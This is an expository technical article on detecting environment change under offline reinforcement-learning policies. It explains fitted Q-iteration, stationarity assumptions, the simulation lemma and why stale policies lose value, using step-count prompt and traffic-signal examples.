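# Detecting when the environment has shifted under an offline reinforcement-learning policy

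## Offline reinforcement learning and the assumption of a constant environment

In offline reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer derives a rule for making repeated decisions from records of past decisions, such as hospital charts, phone app logs or a robot's sensor data. The computer receives no new data while it learns, and the rule is used only once it is finished. This approach relies on the assumption that the environment in which the rule will be used behaves like the one that produced the records. The assumption often fails because viruses mutate, hospitals change their routines, and app users tire of notifications. A rule learned before such a change keeps producing decisions afterward, and nothing in those decisions shows that they are out of date.

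### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the general setting, in which an agent interacts with an environment. The agent is the decision-maker, usually a program, and the environment is whatever its decisions act on. At each decision time, the agent observes a state (a description of the present situation) and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number measuring how good the immediate result was, and the environment moves to a new state. Given the current state and action, the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function gives the expected reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action.

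In an invented example, a phone app tosses a coin each week to decide whether to send each user a prompt, a short message suggesting a walk. The designers want to learn what prompts do. Without a prompt, users average 6,000 steps a day. For the first 16 weeks, a prompt adds 300 steps a day. In weeks 17 to 22, after users have tired of the messages, a prompt reduces the average by 200 steps a day. The action is to send or not to send, and the reward is that week's average daily step count. The state could be last week's steps or something more detailed. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, used mood scores, step counts and minutes of sleep in a real study of medical interns.

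Whether an environment changes over time depends partly on what its designers include in the state. Nearly all the theory relies on the Markov property, which holds when the next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A state that omits something important breaks this property. In the prompt example, if the state holds only last week's steps, a user who has had twenty messages can look identical to a user who has had two. Adding a running count of messages would have captured some of the fatigue in the state, and an environment that seems to change over time might have turned out to follow one fixed law.

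Most decisions also affect more than the next reward. Reinforcement learning accounts for this by adding up all future rewards, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, to give r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ at 0.99, a reward ten decisions away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight; with γ at 0.5, it keeps about 0.1 per cent.

A recent medical study has all these parts. In 2025, the OVISS study used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in patients with septic shock. The state consisted of 14 measurements of the patient. The reward was −20 for death and +1 for a reduction in the dose of another drug, norepinephrine, and the discount factor was 0.99. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) objected that many small rewards for dose reductions could add up and outweigh the penalty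 for death. They also objected that 14 current measurements leave out trends and earlier treatment, so patients who need different care may look the same.

### The optimal Q-function

The central object in what follows is the optimal Q-function, written Q(s, a). It is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. Anyone who had it would have the best policy as well, since in each state the best action is the one with the highest Q-value. In a constant environment it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

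Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

In the prompt example, if the conditions of the first 16 weeks never changed, a prompt affected only the week in which the user received it, and γ were 0.9, prompting every week would yield 6,300 + 0.9 × 6,300 + 0.81 × 6,300 + … = 63,000. This is the Q-value of sending. Skipping one prompt and then prompting as usual would yield 6,000 + 0.9 × 63,000 = 62,700. Sending is therefore better by 300, which is the effect of a single prompt.

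### Fitted Q-iteration

With known transition and reward functions, a computer can solve the Bellman equation directly. An offline learner has only records. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, described a procedure for this situation, building on earlier work, and named it fitted Q-iteration. Its raw material is a set of four-tuples, each holding a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. The procedure turns the Bellman equation into a series of ordinary regressions:

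1. Start with a Q-function that is zero everywhere.
2. For each four-tuple, compute a target: the recorded reward plus γ times the highest current Q-value in the recorded next state.
3. Fit a regression that predicts these targets from the states and actions. The fitted function becomes the new Q-function.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new function, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The first round predicts the immediate reward. On noise-free data from the first 16 weeks of the prompt example, it gives 6,300 for sending and 6,000 for not sending. The second round covers two weeks and gives 11,970 and 11,670. In later rounds the values approach 63,000 and 62,700, while the gap stays at 300. Every round uses the same four-tuples and changes only the targets.

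Step 3 can use any regression method. Ernst and colleagues use ensembles of decision trees, and Li and colleagues use least squares on a set of basis functions, which makes the result's statistical behaviour easier to work out. With some regression methods the estimates never converge, so a fixed number of rounds is the safer stopping rule. Ernst and colleagues give a bound for choosing that number. If the regressions were exact, the policy after N rounds would fall short of the best by at most 2γᴺB/(1 − γ)², where B is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1 in absolute value, 73 rounds guarantee a shortfall below 0.1.

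### Learning from other people's decisions

The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the records. In the prompt example it was a coin toss, but more often it is the habits of professionals. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe data from patients' treatment histories, where the actions are the physicians' choices, as well as data from conversations between customers and human operators and from everything a robot has done in earlier tasks. They write that in medicine, learning from existing records may be the only workable way to use reinforcement learning, because no one would let a half-trained policy treat patients.

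The same caution means that nobody sees the learned policy act before it goes into use. It is meant to differ from the behaviour policy, so the records contain no run of it from start to finish. Analysts can instead use off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from data that another policy collected. OVISS, a study of more than 14,000 patients, projected that following its policy would have cut the odds of death by 19 per cent (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), but no patient in the study received treatment under that policy. Murray and colleagues compare this figure with randomized trials of vasopressin-type drugs, where the relative risk of death was 0.95, with a confidence interval (0.87 to 1.04) consistent with no effect. Odds ratios and relative risks are different measures, but the projected benefit is still larger than one would expect from the trials.

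Another limit of off-policy evaluation is that it estimates how the policy would have performed in the environment where the data were collected. If the environment has since changed, an estimate that is accurate for the old one may be wrong for the present.

Researchers have mostly studied a different difficulty, called distributional shift, which arises even when the environment stays the same. A new policy leads to states that the behaviour policy seldom reached, where the learned values are little better than guesses. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result on imitation, in which the learner is even given the right action for every recorded state. If the learned policy errs in a fraction ε of the recorded situations, the best possible upper bound on its mistakes over H decisions grows as H²ε. If the learner could also collect data while following its own policy, the bound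 would grow only as Hε. For 22 weekly decisions and an error rate of 1 per cent, that is roughly 5 mistakes compared with 0.2.

The usual remedy is conservatism, which keeps the learned policy close to actions that the data cover well. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) treats a change in the environment after data collection as a separate problem. Conservatism gives little protection against such a change. In the prompt example, half of the app's recorded decisions were to send a prompt, so no action has better coverage. Conservatism therefore does not steer the policy away from sending prompts, even though this is the wrong action by week 17.

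### Where the assumption of constancy enters

An environment is stationary if its transition and reward functions do not change over time, and nonstationary otherwise. Ernst and colleagues explicitly assume a "time-invariant" system. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, includes the assumption in its definition of the offline dataset as a collection of trajectories that all follow one transition function. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, observe that offline methods commonly assume stationarity and that the assumption often fails in practice.

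In fitted Q-iteration the exact spot is step 3. Li and colleagues write the regression for N subjects followed over many time points. In each round, the new Q-function is the function Q that minimizes

Σᵢ Σₜ [ Rᵢₜ + γ · max Q_old(a, Sᵢ,ₜ₊₁) − Q(Aᵢₜ, Sᵢₜ) ]²

where S, A and R are the state, action and reward of subject i at time t. The sum runs over every time point, yet Q itself carries no t. One function has to fit the first week and the last. If the environment can change, the correct object is a sequence of functions, one for each time, and the Bellman equation links the function at time t to the one at time t + 1. The four-tuples of Ernst and colleagues do not even include a date, so shuffling the whole record would leave the answer the same.

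In the prompt example, the average effect of a prompt over all 22 weeks is (16 × 300 − 6 × 200) / 22, or about 164 steps a day. The pooled regression therefore estimates that prompts add about 164 steps, and the resulting policy is to prompt everyone every week. The true effect was not 164 in any week. Recruiting more users would not help, because the error does not come from chance, and a larger sample would only estimate the same average more precisely. A regression on weeks 17 to 22 alone would give −200 and the opposite policy. Week 17 is a change point, a time at which the environment's behaviour changes. A policy learned from data before a change point and still used after it is a stale policy.

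Analysts still have a good reason to pool their data, because reinforcement learning needs so much of it. *Statistical limits and conditional complexity in real-world reinforcement learning* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) reviews a standard lower bound for environments with finitely many states and actions. To estimate the optimal Q-function to within ε, a learner needs a number of recorded transitions at least proportional to the number of state-action pairs multiplied by 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this bound by a thousand. Keeping only the last six weeks of the prompt data discards 73 per cent of the record, which is a serious waste if nothing has changed. Li and colleagues note that the stationarity assumption is reasonable for video games and doubtful for traffic signals, mobile health, online commerce and epidemic control. In less clear cases, an analyst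 has to examine the data and be precise about which of several senses of "constant" is at stake.

### Hypothesis tests

Analysts usually check the data for a change with a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, and the alternative is that there was at least one change. A test statistic condenses the data into a single number that tends to be large when the alternative is true. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, often 0.05. The type-I error rate is the probability of reporting a change when there is none, and a sound test keeps it at or below the threshold. Power is the probability of reporting a change when there is one.

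Suppose an analyst of the prompt data suspects a change in week 17 and compares the effect of a prompt before and after it. The true difference is 500 steps, and the estimate also happens to be 500, with a standard error (its typical chance deviation from the truth) of 200. The two-sided p-value is about 0.01, so the analyst reports a change. With a quarter as many users, the standard error doubles to 400, the same estimate has a p-value of about 0.21, and the analyst does not report a change. Over many repetitions, the larger study would detect the change about 70 per cent of the time and the smaller one about 24 per cent. Failing to detect a change may therefore mean only that there were too few data, which is a particular danger soon after a change, when there are hardly any weeks to compare.

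This calculation also assumed that the analyst knew the date of the change. An analyst who does not know it, and tests every week in turn at the same threshold, has many chances to mistake noise for a change, so the type-I error rises well above 5 per cent.

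## What it means for an environment or an optimal policy to be constant

A test for change needs a null hypothesis, and "nothing has changed" can mean several things. The prompt app's users may respond as they always did while the app's own sending rule changes, or their responses may change without altering the best decision. Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2025, distinguish five assumptions. Each concerns all times from some starting date onward:

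- Constant environment: the transition function and the reward function stay the same. Most of the literature means this by "stationary".
- Constant Q-functions: every policy has a Q-function of its own, defined like the optimal one except that the agent follows that policy afterwards. The assumption is that this function stays the same for every stationary policy, meaning every policy whose rule does not depend on the date.
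- Constant optimal Q-function: the Q-function of the best policy stays the same. Those of other policies may change.
- Constant optimal policy: the best action in each state stays the same.
- Constant behaviour policy: the rule that chose the recorded actions stays the same.

An assumption of constancy has a starting date, so it can hold for the last part of a record even if it fails for the record as a whole. For example, if users' responses change in week 17 and then stay the same, the environment is constant from week 17 onward.

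For environments with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, Li and colleagues prove that a constant environment implies constant Q-functions, which imply a constant optimal Q-function, which implies a constant optimal policy. These implications don't involve the behaviour policy, which describes how people or programs choose actions rather than how the environment responds. For example, an app can keep choosing actions with the same fair coin for 22 weeks while its users tire of the messages, or its designers can switch to a loaded coin while users respond exactly as before.

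### Why each assumption leads to the next

In a constant environment, a stationary policy's future rewards from a given state and action have the same distribution at every date, so its Q-function does not change. The optimal policy takes the action with the highest optimal Q-value, so if the optimal Q-function does not change, neither does the optimal policy, provided ties are always broken the same way.

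The step from constant Q-functions to a constant optimal Q-function is harder. In a changing environment the best policy may itself vary with the date, and the assumption concerns only policies that do not. Li and colleagues get around this with policy iteration, a standard method that improves a policy over and over:

1. Take any stationary policy. By assumption, its Q-function does not depend on the date.
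2. Form a new policy that takes, in each state, the action with the highest value in that Q-function. Since the Q-function does not depend on the date, neither does the new policy.
3. By assumption again, the new policy has a constant Q-function. A classical theorem guarantees that it is at least as high as the old one for every state and action.
4. Repeat. The Q-functions keep rising or stay level, and bounded rewards put a ceiling on them, so they approach a limit that is also constant.

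This limit is also the optimal Q-function at every time. To prove this, let Dₜ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the limit and the optimal Q-function at time t. The Bellman equation gives Dₜ ≤ γDₜ₊₁, because differences in next-step values are discounted by γ. Applying this k times gives Dₜ ≤ γᵏDₜ₊ₖ. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, no gap can exceed 20, so after 100 applications the bound is about 0.0005. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the gap is zero.

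The argument assumes that decisions continue forever. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed end date can make the best action depend on the time remaining. Suppose an action gives a reward of −1 now and 2 next week, while doing nothing gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the action is worth 0.8 in every week except the last, when it is worth −1. The best action therefore changes in the last week even though the environment is constant. An analyst of a study with a fixed final week could mistake this change for drift, but can avoid the mistake by including the number of weeks left in the state.

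### Why the chain does not run backwards

Suppose an update to the step counter doubles every count. Under the conditions of the first 16 weeks in the prompt example, a week without a prompt would now yield 12,000 steps a day and a week with one would yield 12,600. The optimal Q-value of sending goes from 63,000 to 126,000, but sending is still the best action. The optimal policy is therefore constant even though the optimal Q-function changes. A test of the Q-function would correctly detect a change, but nobody would need a new policy.

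Other policies can likewise change in value while the optimal Q-function stays constant. Suppose a clinic admits patients, which earns no reward, and then moves each one to a ward for a single treatment decision. Treatment 1 earns 1 in either ward, while treatment 2 earns 0 in ward A and 0.5 in ward B. The clinic uses ward A until June and ward B afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the value of admission is 0.9 in both periods under the optimal policy, which always gives treatment 1. Under a policy that always gives treatment 2, the value is 0 before June and 0.45 afterwards.

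The optimal policy stays optimal after such a move, but a learned policy is seldom exactly optimal. If the records come mostly from ward A, the learned policy may choose the right actions there but the wrong ones in ward B. The move then lowers the policy's reward even though the optimal Q-function has not changed.

Finally, every Q-function can stay constant while the environment changes. Suppose the clinic closes its east waiting room and opens a west one. In either room, each patient brings the same reward and then goes on to the same ward, whatever the staff do. The transition function has changed, since the probability of moving from admission to the east room has dropped from 1 to 0, but every policy's Q-function is the same as before. If the staff's decisions did have an effect in these rooms, a policy could choose well in the east room and badly in the west one, and its value at admission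 would fall with the move, even if the rooms were identical.

### When analysts can pool data from different dates

A constant optimal policy is not enough to justify learning from the whole record at once, because fitted Q-iteration estimates values first and then derives actions from them.

Pooling data from before and after the step counts doubled can make helpful prompts look harmful. Suppose the app sent prompts in 90 per cent of user-weeks before the update and in 10 per cent over an equally long period afterwards, and the state records nothing that would reveal the update. The weeks with a prompt then average 0.9 × 6,300 + 0.1 × 12,600 = 6,930 steps a day, and the weeks without one average 0.1 × 6,000 + 0.9 × 12,000 = 11,400. The pooled regression makes prompts look harmful by 4,470 steps a day, although they helped in every week of the record. The error requires both the jump in step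 counts and the change in the sending rule. If the app had sent prompts at the same rate throughout, the pooled regression would have shown a benefit from sending them.

If the optimal Q-function is constant over time, the Bellman equation gives the same expected target for a given state and action at every date. A regression on data from mixed dates therefore estimates a single function, even if the behaviour policy chose some actions more often at some dates than at others.

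Earlier work on state abstraction, which treats several states as one to make a problem smaller, reached a matching result. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of the environments described here), Walsh, Li and Littman grade abstractions by what the merged states must have in common: the transitions and rewards, the Q-functions of all policies, the optimal Q-function, the best action and its value, or the best action alone. They report that Q-learning, which updates its estimates one observation at a time, converges to an optimal policy if the merged states share the optimal Q-function. If the states share only the best action, it can converge to a suboptimal policy. If they share the best action and its value, the estimates may never converge unless the behaviour policy is fixed, but the policy they lead to is optimal.

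Pooling weeks merges states in this way. Including the date in the state makes any environment formally constant, because "sedentary in week 3" and "sedentary in week 20" become different states. But then no state recurs, and data from one week can't inform decisions in another. Leaving the date out merges these states, which is safe if they share an optimal Q-function.

Li and colleagues built their test on the optimal Q-function, partly because the alternatives are harder to test. A transition function has one output for each state variable, so it is difficult to estimate when the state has many variables. Checking the Q-function of every policy is feasible only for the smallest problems, since two actions and 20 states already give more than a million policies that assign one action to each state. The best action may not be unique, and a tiny change in the data can switch it when two actions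 have nearly equal values. They see no need to test the behaviour policy because it doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

### Two definitions of the Q-function at a given time

A constant environment has only one optimal Q-function. In a changing one, two definitions of "the Q-function at time t" are in use. In the first version of their paper, from March 2022, Li and colleagues defined it as the optimal Q-function of a hypothetical environment in which the transitions and rewards of time t last forever. The published version and Chen and Allen instead use the rewards that actually follow, including those after any later change.

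We can call these the frozen and forward-looking definitions. The values they give can differ greatly. For example, say every step brings a reward of 1 until a change and 0 from then on, whatever the agent does, and γ is 0.9. The frozen value before the change is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while the forward-looking value with k steps left before the change is 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ).

| Steps until the change | Frozen value | Forward-looking value |
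|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 9.95 |
| 20 | 10 | 8.78 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.51 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.10 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99 the contrast is starker. Ten steps before the change the frozen value is 100 and the forward-looking one is 9.6.

Under the frozen definition, the Q-function therefore changes on the day the environment does. Under the forward-looking definition, it starts to fall long before then, so an abrupt change in the environment looks like a gradual change in the Q-function.

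Li and colleagues analyze the power of their test for a single change point, with one optimal Q-function at every time before it and another at every time after it. The frozen values in the example follow this pattern. The forward-looking values would follow it only if they stayed at 10 through the last step before the change. Since no reward follows that step, its own reward would have to be 10 instead of 1. Apart from such coincidences, assuming a single abrupt change in the Q-function requires the frozen definition, even though the published paper states the forward-looking one.

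The exception is a change that leaves the best attainable value of every state the same, in which case the Q-function jumps on the day of the change under both definitions. Such a change occurs when two treatments swap rewards, so that the one that earned 1 now earns 0 and vice versa. The state is worth as much as before, provided the decision-maker switches treatments.

The estimates follow the frozen definition. Fitted Q-iteration uses the same function on both sides of the Bellman equation, so when it runs on records from before the change, all with a reward of 1, it returns 10. It cannot return 6.5, because that value depends on an event the records do not contain. Under the forward-looking definition, even a change after the last record alters the Q-function during the recorded period, and no analysis of those data could detect it.

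In the 2022 version, Li and colleagues observed that the control problem cannot be solved without some assumption about the future. They assumed that for a long time after the data end, the transitions and rewards barely change from one step to the next, and proved that the policy with the best frozen value then has nearly the best actual value. An abrupt change soon after the data end would violate this assumption, so the guarantee is weakest where a stale policy is most likely to do harm.

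The frozen definition also makes the hard step of the proof easy. Each date has its own hypothetical constant environment, in which some stationary policy is optimal, so the optimal Q-function is the maximum of the stationary policies' Q-functions. If none of those Q-functions changes from one date to the next, their maximum cannot change either. The policy iteration argument is needed only because the published definition allows the best policy to anticipate later changes.

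In the doubling example, anticipating the change can alter the optimal policy. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 this week and the other gives a reward of 1 next week. With γ = 0.9, the immediate reward is better, at 1 against 0.9. In the week before all rewards double, the delayed reward is worth 1.8, so the best action is different for that one week. This does not happen with prompts that affect only the week in which the user receives them. If users permanently tire of prompts in week 17, the forward-looking value of sending in week 7 is about 61,950 instead of 63,000, because it includes the lower rewards from week 17 onward. The advantage of sending over not sending is still exactly 300 in every week through week 16, then drops to −200 in week 17.

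### Abrupt and gradual change

An environment is piecewise stationary if it is constant between change points and changes abruptly at them. The step counter's software update and a hospital's adoption of a new protocol on a set day are both abrupt changes. Fatigue, waning immunity and wear in a robot's joints are more likely to cause gradual change. The alternative hypothesis in Li and colleagues' test is that the optimal Q-function has at least one change point, smooth or abrupt.

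When an environment changes gradually, the reward function can start to change before the optimal policy does. Suppose a prompt adds 300 steps through week 10, and its effect then falls by 50 steps every week. The reward function begins to change in week 11, but the old policy remains optimal through week 16, when the effect reaches zero and the two actions tie. The best action changes in week 17, when the effect turns negative. An early alarm would give the policy's owners time to prepare during the six weeks in between. If the effect instead changed abruptly from 300 to −200, the reward function and the best action would change together, and the old policy would be wrong from the first day.

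When an environment changes gradually, any stretch of data long enough to give a precise estimate mixes several environments. In a piecewise stationary environment, by contrast, the weeks since the last change point all follow the same law.

### Shifts that come from other causes

Records can differ from one period to the next even when the transitions and rewards have not changed. The simplest cause is a new behaviour policy. If the app's designers go from sending prompts in half of all user-weeks to sending them in 90 per cent, the average step count rises from 6,150 to 6,270, with no change in how users respond. A detector that tracks only the average would report a change. Li and colleagues criticize a rival method because it looks for changes in the overall distribution of states and rewards, and so may react to a change in the behaviour policy.

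The mix of states can change too. Suppose prompts add 500 steps a day for sedentary users and subtract 100 for active ones, who find them annoying. With equal numbers of both, the average effect is 200. If a new intake of users is 10 per cent sedentary and 90 per cent active, the average effect is −40, even though prompts affect each group as before. If the state records whether a user is sedentary, the Q-function is unchanged, and so is the best policy, which is to send prompts only to sedentary users. Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that the Q-function does not include the distribution of states or the behaviour policy, so both can vary over time without affecting the best decisions.

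If the state does not record who is sedentary, the same new intake does change the environment, as far as the analyst can tell. The expected effect of a prompt on a user about whom nothing is known has fallen from 200 to −40, so the best single decision for everyone has changed from sending to not sending. A policy that treats all users alike is now out of date. Retraining it on recent data would fix this, but recording activity levels would be better, because prompts could then still help the sedentary tenth.

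Two checks can help an analyst find an unrecorded variable of this sort. One is a statistical test of the Markov property, since a hidden variable often makes older history useful for predicting what comes next. The other compares users who enrolled at different times, because fatigue depends on the time since each user joined, while a heatwave or a software update affects everyone on the same date. If everyone joins in the same week, fatigue and a change in the outside world look identical.

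People who maintain prediction models make a similar distinction. Covariate shift means that a model's inputs have a new distribution while their relation to the outcome stays the same, and concept drift means that the relation itself has changed. A new mix of states resembles covariate shift, and a new transition or reward function resembles concept drift, but the correspondence is loose. The doubled step counts are concept drift for a model that predicts steps, and they ruin its predictions, but they don't harm a policy for sending prompts. A policy also influences which states occur, so putting a new one into use changes the mix of states, whereas a forecast that nobody acts on has no such effect.

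In offline reinforcement learning, distributional shift is the mismatch between the behaviour policy and the learned policy, which is different from all of these. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) investigates merging states to narrow this mismatch. With fewer distinct states, the records cover more of the situations that the learned policy would meet. More varied records from the same period would also narrow the mismatch, but would not help against a later change in the environment.

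In the prompt example, the designers could tell the two problems apart by deciding by coin toss again for some users. If the environment hasn't changed, users in the same state will respond to the prompts as they did in the old records, even if the learned policy is doing badly. If their responses differ by more than chance would explain, the records no longer describe the users, and any policy learned from those records is suspect.

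## Why a policy learned from old data loses value

A stale policy may lose a great deal of value after a change, or none. The loss depends on the size of the change, the weight given to later rewards, and whether a different action is now best. The shift is the difference between a policy's value in the old environment and its value in the new one, whereas the loss is the difference, within the new environment, between the value of the stale policy and that of the best available policy. When the step counter's update doubled every count, the value of prompting every week shifted by 63,000, but the loss was zero because prompting was still the best choice.

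### A bound on the shift and the loss

The simulation lemma bounds both amounts. It originally concerned a learner whose model of the environment is slightly wrong, but it applies equally to a change over time if we treat the old environment as the imperfect model.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, and the change moves the expected reward of any state and action by at most e. The usual measure of change in transitions is total variation distance, the share of probability that must move between next states to turn the old distribution into the new one. Suppose this distance is at most p for every state and action. With p = 0.02, at most two visits in a hundred lead to a different next state than they would have before.

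Let D be the largest shift in a fixed policy's value over all starting states. If we follow the policy for one step from the same state in both environments, the two values can differ for three reasons:

1. The immediate reward can differ by up to e.
2. The next state can differ. At worst, a share p of the probability moves from a state with the highest possible value, R/(1 − γ), to a state worth nothing. After discounting, this costs γpR/(1 − γ).
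3. Where both environments lead to the same next state, the policy's value from there on can still differ by up to D, or γD after discounting.

Therefore D ≤ e + γpR/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives

D ≤ e/(1 − γ) + γpR/(1 − γ)²

With R = 1, γ = 0.9, e = 0.05 and p = 0.02, the reward term is 0.5 and the transition term is 1.8, so the value shifts by at most 2.3 out of a possible 10. The same bound comes from writing the difference in value as a discounted sum of one-step errors, as *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) does for the transition term. Each step adds at most 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23 before discounting, and 0.23 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 2.3.

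*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the bound on the loss follows from the bound on the change in a policy's value. In the old environment, the stale policy was at least as good as the policy that is now best. The change lowered the stale policy's value by at most 2.3 and raised the other's by at most 2.3, so the loss is at most 4.6. This assumes that the stale policy was optimal before the change. A learned policy usually was not, and its original errors add to the loss.

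The factor of two arises because a change can harm one option while it improves another. Suppose two routes each give a reward of 0.5 per step forever, so both are worth 5, and the policy takes the first. After the change, the first route gives 0.45 per step and has a 2 per cent chance per step of ending in a state that gives no reward. The second gives 0.55 per step and has a 2 per cent chance per step of reaching a state that gives 1 per step forever. The first route is now worth 3.8 and the second 6.2. Each value has changed by 1.2, but a policy that stays on the first route is worth 2.4 less than one that switches to the second.

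### Why small changes in transitions weigh so much

The bound divides the change in rewards, e, by 1 − γ, but the change in transitions, p, by (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, it multiplies e by 10 and p by 90. A lower reward reduces the return each time the policy collects it, but a changed transition can put the agent in a bad state, where it may lose reward at every later step.

Lobel and Parr illustrate the effect with two states. In the old environment, the agent never leaves the state it starts in. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step, for a value of 10, and the second gives 0. After the change, the first state's reward drops to 0.95 and the agent slips into the second with probability 0.02 at each step. It has an 82 per cent chance of still being in the first state after 10 steps, and a 36 per cent chance after 50. The value of the first state falls to 8.05. The lower reward alone would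 have reduced it by 0.5, and the slipping alone by 1.5. In effect, the 2 per cent chance of slipping reduces the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882.

The fall in this example is 1.95, which is less than the 2.3 that the lemma allows. Lobel and Parr prove that no pair of environments within the same limits can do worse. The exact bound for R = 1 is

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e)/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The classic bound is looser because it counts a fresh 2 per cent of misdirected probability at every step. After 50 steps that adds up to all the probability there is, and the count still continues. The overestimate is small when γ is low and enormous when γ is close to 1. The table keeps e = 0.05 and p = 0.02:

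| γ | Maximum value | Reward term | Transition term | Classic bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 2.30 | 1.95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 198 | 203 | 68.1 |

At γ = 0.99, the discount factor used in the OVISS study of vasopressin, the classic bound is more than twice the maximum value, so it is uninformative. The exact bound still limits the shift in value to 68 per cent of the maximum, but doubling it to bound the loss gives 136 per cent, which again exceeds the maximum.

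### Why the bound is a ceiling and not a forecast

A change reaches the bound only if it affects every state the policy visits, always in the same harmful direction, and sends the agent from the best possible state to the worst. Most changes do much less harm, and some can raise the policy's value.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average change in transitions over the states and actions the policy visits, instead of the largest change. Its constant is twice as large as the one above, so if transitions change by 0.02 everywhere, it allows the policy's value to shift by up to 3.6. If they change by that much only in states where the policy spends 1 per cent of its discounted time, the limit drops to 0.036. For example, a hospital could rewrite its protocol for a rare complication and barely affect a policy for routine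 cases.

Nobody knows e and p in advance. An analyst can use the lemma to calculate how much damage a change of a given size could do, but has to estimate that size from data collected after the change.

### When a stale policy does no harm

A policy depends only on the order of the Q-values in each state. Suppose the best action's Q-value is 300 above the second-best's, and a change in the environment moves every optimal Q-value by at most 140. At worst, the best action's value falls by 140 and the second-best's rises by 140, which still leaves a gap of 20. In general, the best action in a state stays the same if every optimal Q-value there moves by less than half the gap between the best and second-best actions.

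The simulation lemma also implies that the optimal Q-function can change by at most 2.3 in the worked case, so an action that leads by more than 4.6 out of 10 is certain to remain the best. Few single decisions have a lead that large. In the prompt example, sending leads by only 300 out of 63,000, less than half a per cent, because one week's prompt has little effect on a total summed over many weeks.

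The half-gap condition is sufficient but not necessary for the best action to stay the same, because movement common to all actions cancels out. If users tire permanently in week 17, the optimal Q-value of sending falls from 63,000 to 59,800 and that of not sending falls from 62,700 to 60,000. Not sending becomes the better action because sending led by only 300 and its value fell by 500 more. If both values had fallen by 3,000, sending would still be the better action.

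A policy that takes the wrong action may lose little value. A policy that still prompts every week is now worth 58,000, and the best policy, which never prompts, is worth 60,000. The old policy's value has fallen by 5,000, but switching to the best policy would recover only 2,000 of that, or about 3 per cent of the best policy's value. No policy could recover the other 3,000, because prompts have stopped working.

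### Experiments with unchanged policies

In *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020) simulated a grid of 16 intersections. A separate learning program controlled the signals at each intersection and was rewarded for reducing waiting time. At first, one vehicle entered each of eight routes every three seconds. After 20,000 time steps, the north–south routes received one vehicle every six seconds and the west–east routes one every two seconds, so total traffic stayed the same but more of it ran west–east. At the same time, the researchers turned off all learning and exploration, leaving the signals with the policies they had learned under balanced traffic.

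Total waiting time rose rapidly and then kept oscillating. It stayed bounded because some of the old decisions were still sensible, such as switching the lights when one direction was congested. In a second experiment, the signals kept learning. Those that measured both the queues and the density of approaching traffic soon recovered their earlier performance, which suggests that most of the damage in the first experiment was avoidable. Signals that measured only the queues had more trouble, and their performance dropped again when the unbalanced traffic returned. Alegre and colleagues concluded that better sensors might help more than better learning algorithms.

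These programs learned by trial and error in the simulator rather than from a fixed dataset, but once learning stopped, their policies became stale in the same way. Later traffic studies suggest how large a change has to be before it matters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller on a single pattern of origins and destinations at a simulated intersection. The controller performed well on similar patterns but deteriorated on very different ones. A controller trained on varied patterns beat conventional vehicle-actuated signals even on highly dissimilar traffic. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) tested a milder change, with 15 per cent more or less traffic than in training. With less traffic, the unchanged policy produced an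 average delay of 26.3 seconds per vehicle, compared with 35.8 for actuated signals and 43.3 for fixed timing. It also kept its advantage with more traffic. These comparisons show that the old policy was still worth using, but measuring its loss would require comparing it with a policy trained on the new traffic.

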